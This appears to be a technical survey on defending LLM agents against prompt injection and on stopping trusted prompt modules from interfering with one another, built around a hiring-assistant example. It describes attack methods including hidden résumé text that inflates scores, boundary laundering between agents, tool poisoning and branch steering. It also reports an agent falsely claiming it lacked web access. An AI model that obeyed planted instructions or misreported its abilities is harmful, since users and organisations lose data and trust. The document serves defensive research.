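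For prompt injection, untrusted text takes the place of the first group, and the actions that the developer wants to protect take the place of what the second group sees. Let *s* be the developer's instructions, *u* the user's request, *o* and *o′* any two untrusted texts, and *A* a protected action. Noninterference then requires

P(A | s, u, o) = P(A | s, u, o′)

The comparison is between probabilities because a model's output is partly random. If *A* is sending an email outside the company, the probability of *A* must be the same for every possible résumé.

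A single shared context cannot guarantee that the two probabilities stay close for every possible résumé, as the definition requires. *AgentSecBench* (2026) represents an agent's input as the trusted instructions joined to the untrusted observations, and self-attention does not separate the two. Training may keep the probabilities close for every résumé anyone has tried, but nothing in the model enforces this for the rest.

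Applying the definition to every action would also make the assistant useless, because an applicant's score has to depend on the résumé. The developer therefore has to decide which parts of which actions the résumé may affect. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) points out that when all sources share one context, any of them can fill any field of an action. A list of permitted tool calls can block a forbidden web address, but it can't express the rule that a PDF must never supply the name of the repository the agent writes to.

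### A planner and a reader

In April 2023 Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In the hiring assistant, the pattern would work like this:

1. A recruiter asks the assistant to score an application and reply to the applicant. The planner receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the résumé.
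2. The planner calls the résumé reader. Ordinary code stores the résumé's text in a variable and tells the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner has the quarantined model score the contents of that variable against the rubric. The code stores the score in a second variable.
4. Following the planner's instructions, the code sends an invitation if the score is 4 or more and a rejection if it is lower.

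The white line in the résumé reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email or open files. But that model can still follow the line and return a 4, and the code will then send the invitation. The pattern protects the *control flow* (which actions the agent takes and in what order) but not the data those actions use.

### CaMeL's fixed program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which builds on this pattern. Its planner writes the whole plan as a Python program before the application reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a security policy. If the hiring assistant's program tried to email a manager's private notes to an address taken from a résumé, the interpreter could block the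 call because the applicant isn't allowed to read them.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the guarantee *control-flow integrity* in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Untrusted data can't add a step to the program, but it can determine which existing branch runs. They call this *branch steering*. The hiring assistant's program contains both the invitation and the rejection, so an applicant who manipulates the score is steering a branch. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, since the planner reads both.

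*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Later tests found larger drops in task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In most of the failures, the planner had finalized its program before a tool result showed that the task needed another step.

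These figures leave out some of the loss in task completion, because the researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its task completion in AgentDojo's banking environment. A developer who wants to control where data goes, as well as the sequence of actions, should therefore expect the application to complete fewer tasks.

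Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to escape the tags. First, if a secret condition makes the program skip a change to a variable, the interpreter doesn't tag the variable as secret, although its unchanged value reveals the condition. Second, the ordinary code around the interpreter retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

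They built an alternative system and gave a machine-checked proof that it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. The proof accounts for what an attacker could learn from a program that fails to finish. An agent built on the system did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof concerns how labels spread through a program, but a developer still has to choose the labels and rules, and a poor choice can permit a harmful action.

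*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence that isolates planning, with five models. Attack success rates were mostly below 3% with these defences, compared with 34.7% to 50.4% for an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed depended heavily on the model and was only 26.3% in one case.

### When one isolated agent instructs another

Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a system much like the hiring assistant. A user asked an orchestrating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. One sub-agent searched the applicant database and another handled messages. All three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

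As CaMeL guarantees, the planted instruction did not change the programs of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats its caller as its user, so its planner treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

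Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that if agents can pass tool results to one another in their instructions, some user requests will always allow boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the call if the instructions depend on any tool's output, and the receiving planner gets only the names of the data values.

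The test used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The separate inputs reduced task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

The attacks' zero success rate against multi-CaMeL is weak evidence by itself because the attacks were weak. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that as general robustness. Multi-CaMeL's design is better evidence because it removes the route that the successful attacks used. However, it inherits CaMeL's flaw in handling skipped changes to variables, so the current interpreter can miss some cases in which the instructions depend on untrusted data. The study is also not fully independent,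 since one of its authors helped design CaMeL.

### Trust labels in FIDES

CaMeL's planner cannot read a document and then change its plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner do this but then restricts what the planner may do next. *Information-flow control* means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data, and anything derived from it, may go.

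FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists the people who may read it. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read the interview notes, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the salary plan. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

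The application checks the labels before each tool call, and a developer can apply either or both of two rules. The first permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the arguments for it came from trusted data. The second permits the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. Zheng and colleagues' guard against conflicts between skills checks recipients in a similar way.

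When the hiring assistant opens a résumé, FIDES puts the untrusted text in a variable, as the dual LLM pattern does, so the planner's context stays trusted. If the planner looks inside the variable, its context becomes untrusted and the first rule blocks any later email. The planner can instead ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A developer may allow the planner to act on that answer because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain a new instruction. A score from 1 to 5 carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The restriction stops a résumé from dictating an email, but injected text can still change a yes-or-no answer that decides whether the applicant gets an interview.

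FIDES's formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It prevents the agent from passing secret data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but an observer might still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference "too restrictive" because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly take any publicly visible action. FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it does not protect against the tool poisoning that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

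Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES, which they excluded after inspection. They excluded a success if, for example, the rules allowed the message or the attack changed only the text of an answer. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

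| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, fell from about 82% for the ordinary agent without rules to 52% for FIDES. Part of this loss occurred because the model sometimes confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

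The perfect security result depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could arrive. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues recovered some of the lost tasks by telling the planner about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, their agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

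### A separate space for each app

IsolateGPT (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) runs each app in its own execution space. In the hiring assistant, the vendor's résumé reader and the email tool would run separately. The assistant would then prepare emails without the résumé reader's tool description in its context, so that description could not change how it uses the email tool. This would prevent the kind of shadowing that leaked the WhatsApp history. Separate contexts can also stop trusted modules from interfering with one another, as the next section explains.

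The protection assumes that the system controls every exchange between the spaces. According to Wang and colleagues, IsolateGPT asks the user to authorise data transfers between isolated parts. A user who approves a transfer of applicant summaries may not notice an instruction inside one of them. The separation also does not stop an attack that needs only one app, such as a line in a résumé that raises the score. Wang and colleagues class IsolateGPT among the defences that need a person's help when the right action depends on what the agent reads, but they did not test it.

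### Permissions for each tool call

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this principle to every tool call. According to *CapLite* (2026), a model reads the user's request and writes a policy, and fixed code checks each call against it. Some read-only tools are always allowed. The model can update the policy after each successful call.

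If a recruiter asks the assistant to score an application and reply, the policy might permit it to open that application and send one email to the applicant. If the résumé contained an instruction to email the salary plan to another address, Progent's code would block that email. Progent guarantees that no call outside the policy runs, but a language model writes the policy and may revise it after reading text that an attacker planted. Progent also checks a call's arguments without tracking where they came from, so it can't distinguish an address that the recruiter typed from the same address in a résumé.

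Progent's developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, repeated the test in June 2026 with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles. They also wrote an adaptive attack that tried to persuade the policy-writing model to allow the harmful action by presenting it as a routine, approved step. The table gives averages over three runs.

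| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

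The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, unlike the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used against 12 other defences. But it was a single handwritten template, and its gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to obey it. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only permitted tools. They tested eight user tasks per environment. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

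Wang and colleagues tested Progent, MELON and Task Shield on the same tasks. Progent blocked nearly every attack that switched the agent to a different tool. However, with no attack, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. Its runs took 79% as long as those of an undefended agent, because Progent often stopped them early.

A more reliable policy checker cannot fix an incomplete policy, because it can enforce only the rules that someone has written. *Agenra* (2026) presents a permission system whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, but the developer still has to classify the sources and describe the tools' effects correctly.

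Another design replaces fixed rules with a second model's judgement. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short structured history, but never the raw web page or email. It checks whether the tool suits the application, whether the action serves the request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a check fails, it explains the fault and the agent proposes another call.

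Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. That loss is much smaller than those measured for CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. The evidence of security is also weaker, because they used seven kinds of handwritten attack, none optimised against AgentVisor, and a model's judgement comes with no guarantee. An attacker's words could still reach the checking model in the arguments of a proposed call. The application also runs the agent's second proposal without checking it again.

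### False information in permitted data

All these designs let some untrusted data affect the result, because otherwise the agent could not do its work. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between data that an agent mistakes for a command and data that manipulates the agent's judgement. Isolation addresses the first problem but does little about the second.

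In FIDES, for example, a quarantined model might summarise three emails for the planner to send to a colleague. If one email contained an instruction to produce an empty summary, the planner could send one message to the right person, as the policy requires, but the message would be blank. A stricter policy could require the message to come from trusted data, but then the agent could not summarise emails from strangers. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text.

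In tests by Wang and colleagues, Progent, like MELON, did little to stop attacks that altered a detail, a condition or a calculation, because its policy permitted the resulting calls. Similarly, an applicant who gets a 4 in the hiring assistant triggers a permitted email to a permitted address.

A developer can limit such attacks by restricting what the quarantined model may return. If the model must list the years of experience for each job, code can add them up and check the total against the five-year requirement. The output would then have no field for a mark, even if a line in the application asked for a high one. The applicant could still invent a job, and isolation cannot detect that.

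### Tasks that delegate decisions to a document

Isolation can stop an agent from following a document's instructions even when the user wants it to. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Once the FIDES planner reads the file, the planner's context is untrusted and the rules block the payment. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended. The failures help explain why the completion rate for banking tasks was 52.5% with FIDES and 98.8% without it.

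Some tasks of this kind can work with restricted answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. A quarantined model first answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date, time and participants in a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading the email. An attacker's email could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but it couldn't make the agent send a file.

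This works because the user's request already names the only action that might follow. A request to follow a project's setup guide doesn't name the actions in advance, so the developer must either trust the guide or ask a person to approve the steps. Narisetty and colleagues say nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an application can secure, and they call this the deepest open problem in the area.

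An agent can also appear to succeed at such a task by ignoring the document. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the planner, which judged a transaction suspicious from its size alone and changed the password. The benchmark recorded a success, although the agent might have needed the descriptions to make that decision properly.

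### Fewer permissions and restricted recipients

Simpler measures can limit the damage from an injection without a special interpreter or a system of labels. The hiring company could score résumés in a model call that has no tools and returns only a number. Ordinary code could then choose one of two fixed emails and send it to the address on the application form. A line planted in a résumé could still change the score, but it could not open another applicant's file, write to the company's memory or choose who receives an email. This design suits the hiring assistant because its steps are always the same, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which needs its tools.

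When an agent needs both private data and tools, the developer can restrict where the data can go. Under Costa and colleagues' rule on permitted readers, the agent can send data only to people who were already allowed to read it. This limits the effect of an injection, but they point out that it does not prevent one by itself, because planted text can still influence a tool call. An agent with no access to external email, web addresses or public repositories would have even fewer ways to leak data. But developers can overlook less obvious channels, such as the specially formatted answer that caused a Mac's Terminal program to send out customer data.

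### Human confirmation

Many agents ask the user to approve consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues measured how far labels could reduce these requests, counting only tasks the agent completed. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average across the whole set of tasks. Adding labels and asking only about calls that broke a rule reduced this to 32.4, with no loss of completed tasks. FIDES needed 18.8 approvals.

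Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which makes the data trusted from then on. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). But a user who doesn't review each action has fewer chances to notice a mistake, and one who endorses an email without seeing a planted instruction has authorised the agent to follow that instruction.

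In a test on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack, while attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. The tasks were unusually easy to isolate because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what other users had written.

Kolluri and colleagues ran these experiments without real users, assuming that a person would approve every harmless action and stop every malicious one. The testers in Anthropic's study did far worse. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead to *confirmation fatigue*, in which people approve actions without considering them. Fewer requests should help, but only if the remaining ones show the user what matters, which Cursor's dialog did not do in the WhatsApp attack. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying where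 the data came from and whether it is trusted, but leave the design of the display to future work.

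## Keeping trusted modules from disturbing one another

Trust labels can keep a stranger's text away from an agent's tools, but they would not stop the officer's sentence about warmth from raising an applicant's score. The communications department has authority over the tone module and the recruiters over the rubric, so a system such as FIDES would label both as trusted and let either influence any action. The developer instead has to control which modules the model reads when it produces a score, or which module takes precedence when it reads both.

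### Stating scope and precedence

The easiest fix is to add more text. The tone module could begin with a line that limits it to emails, and the system prompt could say that scores must be based only on the rubric. Both modules stay in the context, so this fix depends on how well the model follows the added lines.

The evidence for such lines is mostly indirect. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's scenarios, a stated limit stopped two models from sending unapproved external emails. Keeping a friendly tone from affecting a judgement is a vaguer requirement than not sending an email, and a model may fail at it without breaking any rule it could identify. A precedence rule applies only when instructions conflict, and the sentence about warmth doesn't contradict the rubric.

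A priority number in the code may not affect which section of a prompt the model follows when two conflict. The composer in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses its priorities only to order the sections, and doesn't tell the model which one takes precedence.

*LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter way to state scope, using a markup language in which each instruction has a name and a final section names the one to carry out. In one example, the prompt contains instructions to list five fruits, add 12 and 8, and write a haiku, and the final section selects the addition. A model can learn from training examples to carry out only the selected instruction, or the software running the model can hide the others from it. Hind and colleagues report accuracy gains of 74.2 percentage points from training and 29.3 from changes to the software, and call this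 evidence preliminary. The format suits a step that needs one instruction, but a score may depend on several, such as the rubric and a manager's saved preference, and somebody would still have to decide which apply.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

A developer may prefer to leave old text in the context and tell the model to disregard it. Wang and Sun tried several ways of doing this in their test, in which a model has to give the latest word for each category. With 100 updates per category, an instruction to forget the earlier ones raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. The errors also shifted toward words that came just before the instruction. Asking models to work out first which part of the text mattered didn't help either. They correctly said that the answer was at the end of the text but still gave an earlier word.

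A simulated task boundary worked much better. The researchers inserted a made-up exchange in which the user asked for the current words and the assistant answered, then put the remaining updates in a new user message. With 150 updates, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as it had with 30 to 45. But accuracy still fell as updates accumulated, and such a boundary weakens the influence of everything before it, including history the task may need.

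Deleting the old text is more direct. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that removing old tool results from a search agent's context often preserves its accuracy. This may be because the agents gave 53.7% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to tool results. As the title suggests, the method doesn't always work, and an agent may later need a result that was removed.

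### The case study on isolation instructions

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, April 2026) describes one user's attempt to separate parts of a prompt by instruction. The user had built an assistant with an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a mode for examining the system itself. A file describing the user's values and attachments was meant for the emotional mode, and elaborate rules barred the model from using it in the other two.

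Within 48 hours of finishing the system, the user was letting the model make decisions and had replied to a friend's criticism with text the model wrote, without telling the friend. In a redesigned version, the user had to delete the conversation and start a new one to change modes. Cheng and Song report no similar problems with this version, but its analytical mode could no longer use the emotional material.

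This is very weak evidence about isolation instructions. The only user designed both versions, is the paper's first author, and discloses a medical condition that might explain some of the behaviour. The redesign also removed text that invited speculation about the user's psychology, so the new conversations were not the only change. The study recorded what happened to the user but did not test whether the emotional file altered the model's answers in other modes, for example by running the same questions with and without the file.

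Cheng and Song base their main claim on the fact that every earlier token gets some attention weight, which an instruction to ignore the text can't reduce to zero. Such an instruction therefore can't guarantee that the text has no effect, but the argument doesn't show how large the effect is, and they accept that trained models follow instructions much more reliably than chance. They also predict that longer and more precise isolation rules will increase interference, because they describe the forbidden material in more detail, but they leave testing this to others.

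By their account, a token's weight is zero only if it comes after the token the model is processing or is absent. A developer can therefore keep one module from affecting how the model processes another by placing it later in the sequence or leaving it out.

### Loading modules late or not at all

The hiring assistant could leave the tone module out until it has to write an email. Applications with skills or conditional prompt sections already do something similar. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes giving each tool call or skill a fresh context with only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory. The proposal covers faulty tools as well as malicious ones, because the output of either can affect the next step. The paper found no existing agent that did this.

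Late loading works even within one context. The model computes each token only from the tokens before it, so text that the application adds after the score cannot have influenced the score. The hiring assistant could therefore score the résumé, append the tone module, and then write the email with the rubric and résumé still available. Each applicant needs a new context, however, because otherwise the tone module would already be present when the assistant scored the next résumé.

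On-demand loading avoids interference, but a module may be missing when the model needs it. Code can load the tone module reliably because every application ends with an email. When the model has to decide what to open, it often opens nothing, as happened in the tests on large skill libraries.

For tools, Microsoft points to GitHub's MCP server, which had 91 tools, and to the code editor VS Code. Both let agents or users switch groups of tools on and off. Microsoft suggests that a model could first choose a category and then a tool within it, so it never needs the whole list, but did not measure the effect. It also recommends that MCP adopt formal *namespaces*, a standard version of the prefixes that applications such as Claude Code already add to tools' names. A namespace adds almost no overhead and prevents a call to "search" from reaching the wrong server, but it doesn't help the model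 decide which of two clearly named search tools suits the request.

*Routing* applies the same idea to whole prompts. Ordinary code or a separate model call classifies each request and sends it to a prompt that contains only the relevant modules. A separate selection step helped agents find the right skills in a large library, but a router also makes mistakes of its own. Let *b* be the error rate with one broad prompt, *n* the error rate with the correct narrow prompt, and *r* the share of requests that the router sends to the wrong prompt. If every misrouted request fails, routing reduces errors only when

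r + (1 − r)n < b

Suppose the broad prompt fails on 6% of requests and the narrow ones on 1%. Routing then reduces failures only if the router is wrong less than about 5% of the time. A request that belongs to two categories is a problem for any router, since neither narrow prompt has all the modules the request needs.

### Restricting attention between segments

A developer who controls the software that runs the model can keep both modules in the context and block attention between them. The software adds a number, Mᵢⱼ, to each comparison of two tokens before turning the comparisons into weights:

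aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d + Mᵢₘ)

Mᵢⱼ is 0 if token *i* may read token *j* and −∞ if it may not. Since exp(−∞) is zero, a blocked token gets no weight.

Even if the score cannot read the tone module directly, the tone module can still affect it through the résumé, provided the résumé's tokens can read the tone module and the score can read the résumé. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a model for automatic decisions that avoids this by arranging the text as a tree. Each block can read only itself and the blocks above it on its own branch. Those blocks follow the same rule, so no indirect route leads from one branch to another.

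Existing models handle such restrictions poorly without further training. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each segment attends only to itself, except the final one, usually the user's question, which attends to everything. The main purpose of this version is speed, because an application can process a document once and reuse the result.

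Without training, this restriction lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, from 36.05 to 18.32. On LongBench's artificial tasks, such as finding which numbered paragraph an abstract describes, the score fell from 66.99 to 3.65. Li and colleagues then trained the restricted model to imitate the original, and the two scores rose to 37.83 and 67.00. With full attention, the same trained model averaged 38.87, only about one point higher than with the restriction.

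A model can evidently work well even when most segments of its prompt can't attend to one another. But Li and colleagues did not test whether this restriction reduces interference. Their final segment also attends to every module, so a tone module and a rubric could still affect the same answer. To keep the tone module from affecting the score, the developer would have to block the scoring step from attending to it. Developers who use a commercial model through its maker's service usually can't change its attention.

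### What gets lost between separate agents

Anyone can separate contexts without changing the model. Scoring applicants in a call that never receives the tone module gives exact noninterference between the two trusted modules, as long as no text from the tone module reaches that call another way.

The separation can also keep the next step from getting information it needs. If the scoring call passes on only a number from 1 to 5, two applicants with a 3 will get emails based on identical information, even if one lacks experience and the other lacks a licence. A written summary carries more, but its designer has to foresee what the next step needs. The compression format with no field for saved preferences shows how this can go wrong.

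Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 records of multi-agent runs, mostly with models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. The open-source systems they studied failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Of the faults they labelled, 44.2% involved the system's design, 32.3% misalignment between agents, and 23.5% checking the result. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of all faults and wrong assumptions 6.8%.

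In one run, a supervising agent had to log in to a service through a phone agent. The phone agent had the information that the username should be a phone number but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask. They gave up after several failed logins. A single agent with both sets of information in its context would have been more likely to notice the mistake.

These figures are not a direct measure of the cost of separation, because a single agent can also repeat steps or misread a task. The 32.3% comes closest. The systems are also old, but newer models make similar mistakes. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own documents and tools, and no agent could finish the task alone. They found several kinds of failure at the hand-offs:

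- Agents contacted one another mainly when the task named the documents that another agent held. In one legal case, the final report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although an agent that nobody had contacted held it.
- Delegated tasks dropped or changed restrictions such as price ceilings and approval requirements.
- Lead agents submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.
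- No agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, when it could have used a script, and such a report can stop the whole team from trying again.

The agents in this study worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposing interests, so the results don't transfer directly to one company's application. The legal and customer-service tasks, in which the agents cooperated, are the closest match. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not run the same tasks with a single agent that had everything the separate agents had between them.

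*ToMAS* (2026) summarises earlier work in which simpler designs generally did better than agent teams for the same cost and computing power. One of the successful simple designs was a fixed pipeline, however, so these results are stronger evidence against agents that have to negotiate with one another than against dividing work into separate calls.

Adding agents or describing their roles more clearly may not help much either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates between open-weight models. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting the agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Coordination errors occurred in 53% of failed debates and 14% of successful ones. These results are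 only indirect evidence about hand-offs, because debating agents read one another's answers to the same question, while agents in a chain pass on parts of a task. Still, they suggest that missing information matters more than the number of agents.

*Global Coherence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about teams in which every agent is right given its own information but the combined result is wrong. Making some part of the system responsible for the missing information removed these failures, while changing how the models reasoned did not. In the hiring assistant, that part could be a shared record of each application, listing the requirements the applicant did not meet.

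### Moving fixed rules into code

Some rules can be applied by ordinary code instead of a model. One line of code can apply the hiring company's threshold of 4 the same way whatever the prompt contains. Code can also keep repeated facts consistent. OpenDev's prompt templates take tool names from one central list, so a developer who renames a tool changes one entry instead of searching every template.

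There is little direct evidence on how much this improves results. In the closest result from Cemri and colleagues, task success rose 9.4% in one framework after they gave a single agent the final say, though elsewhere in the paper they attribute the gain to better role descriptions. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the mechanism that connects them carries out the checks. This is a reason to put checks in code, but they did not test such a mechanism against a version without one.

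Code can apply only rules that somebody can state exactly. It can compare a score with 4, but it can't judge whether an applicant's work on a charity's accounts counts as relevant experience. A model has to make that judgement, and other modules can still affect it.

### Two repairs to the hiring assistant

The company's engineer could move the email into a separate call, so that the sentence about warmth no longer raises anyone's score. But the email call would have instructions to dwell on an applicant's strengths and only a number to work from, so it might invent strengths. Giving it the résumé would help, but the two calls might read the résumé differently. For example, the scoring call could count three years of experience while the email praises the applicant for five. A better compromise is to have the scoring call fill in a short form with two strengths and any unmet requirement,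 which the email call must use, though the form can still omit something important.

Alternatively, the engineer could keep one context and move the five-year requirement into code. The model would report the applicant's years of experience, and the code would cap the score at 3 for anyone with fewer than five. The tone module could then no longer raise an applicant with three years to a 4 by making strengths count for more. It could still affect other parts of the score, and perhaps how generously the model counts the years.

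The code would also introduce a new error by rejecting an applicant with four years of unusually relevant work whom a recruiter might have wanted to meet. If a manager noted in the memory file that three years were enough, the cap would stay the same until somebody changed the number in the code.
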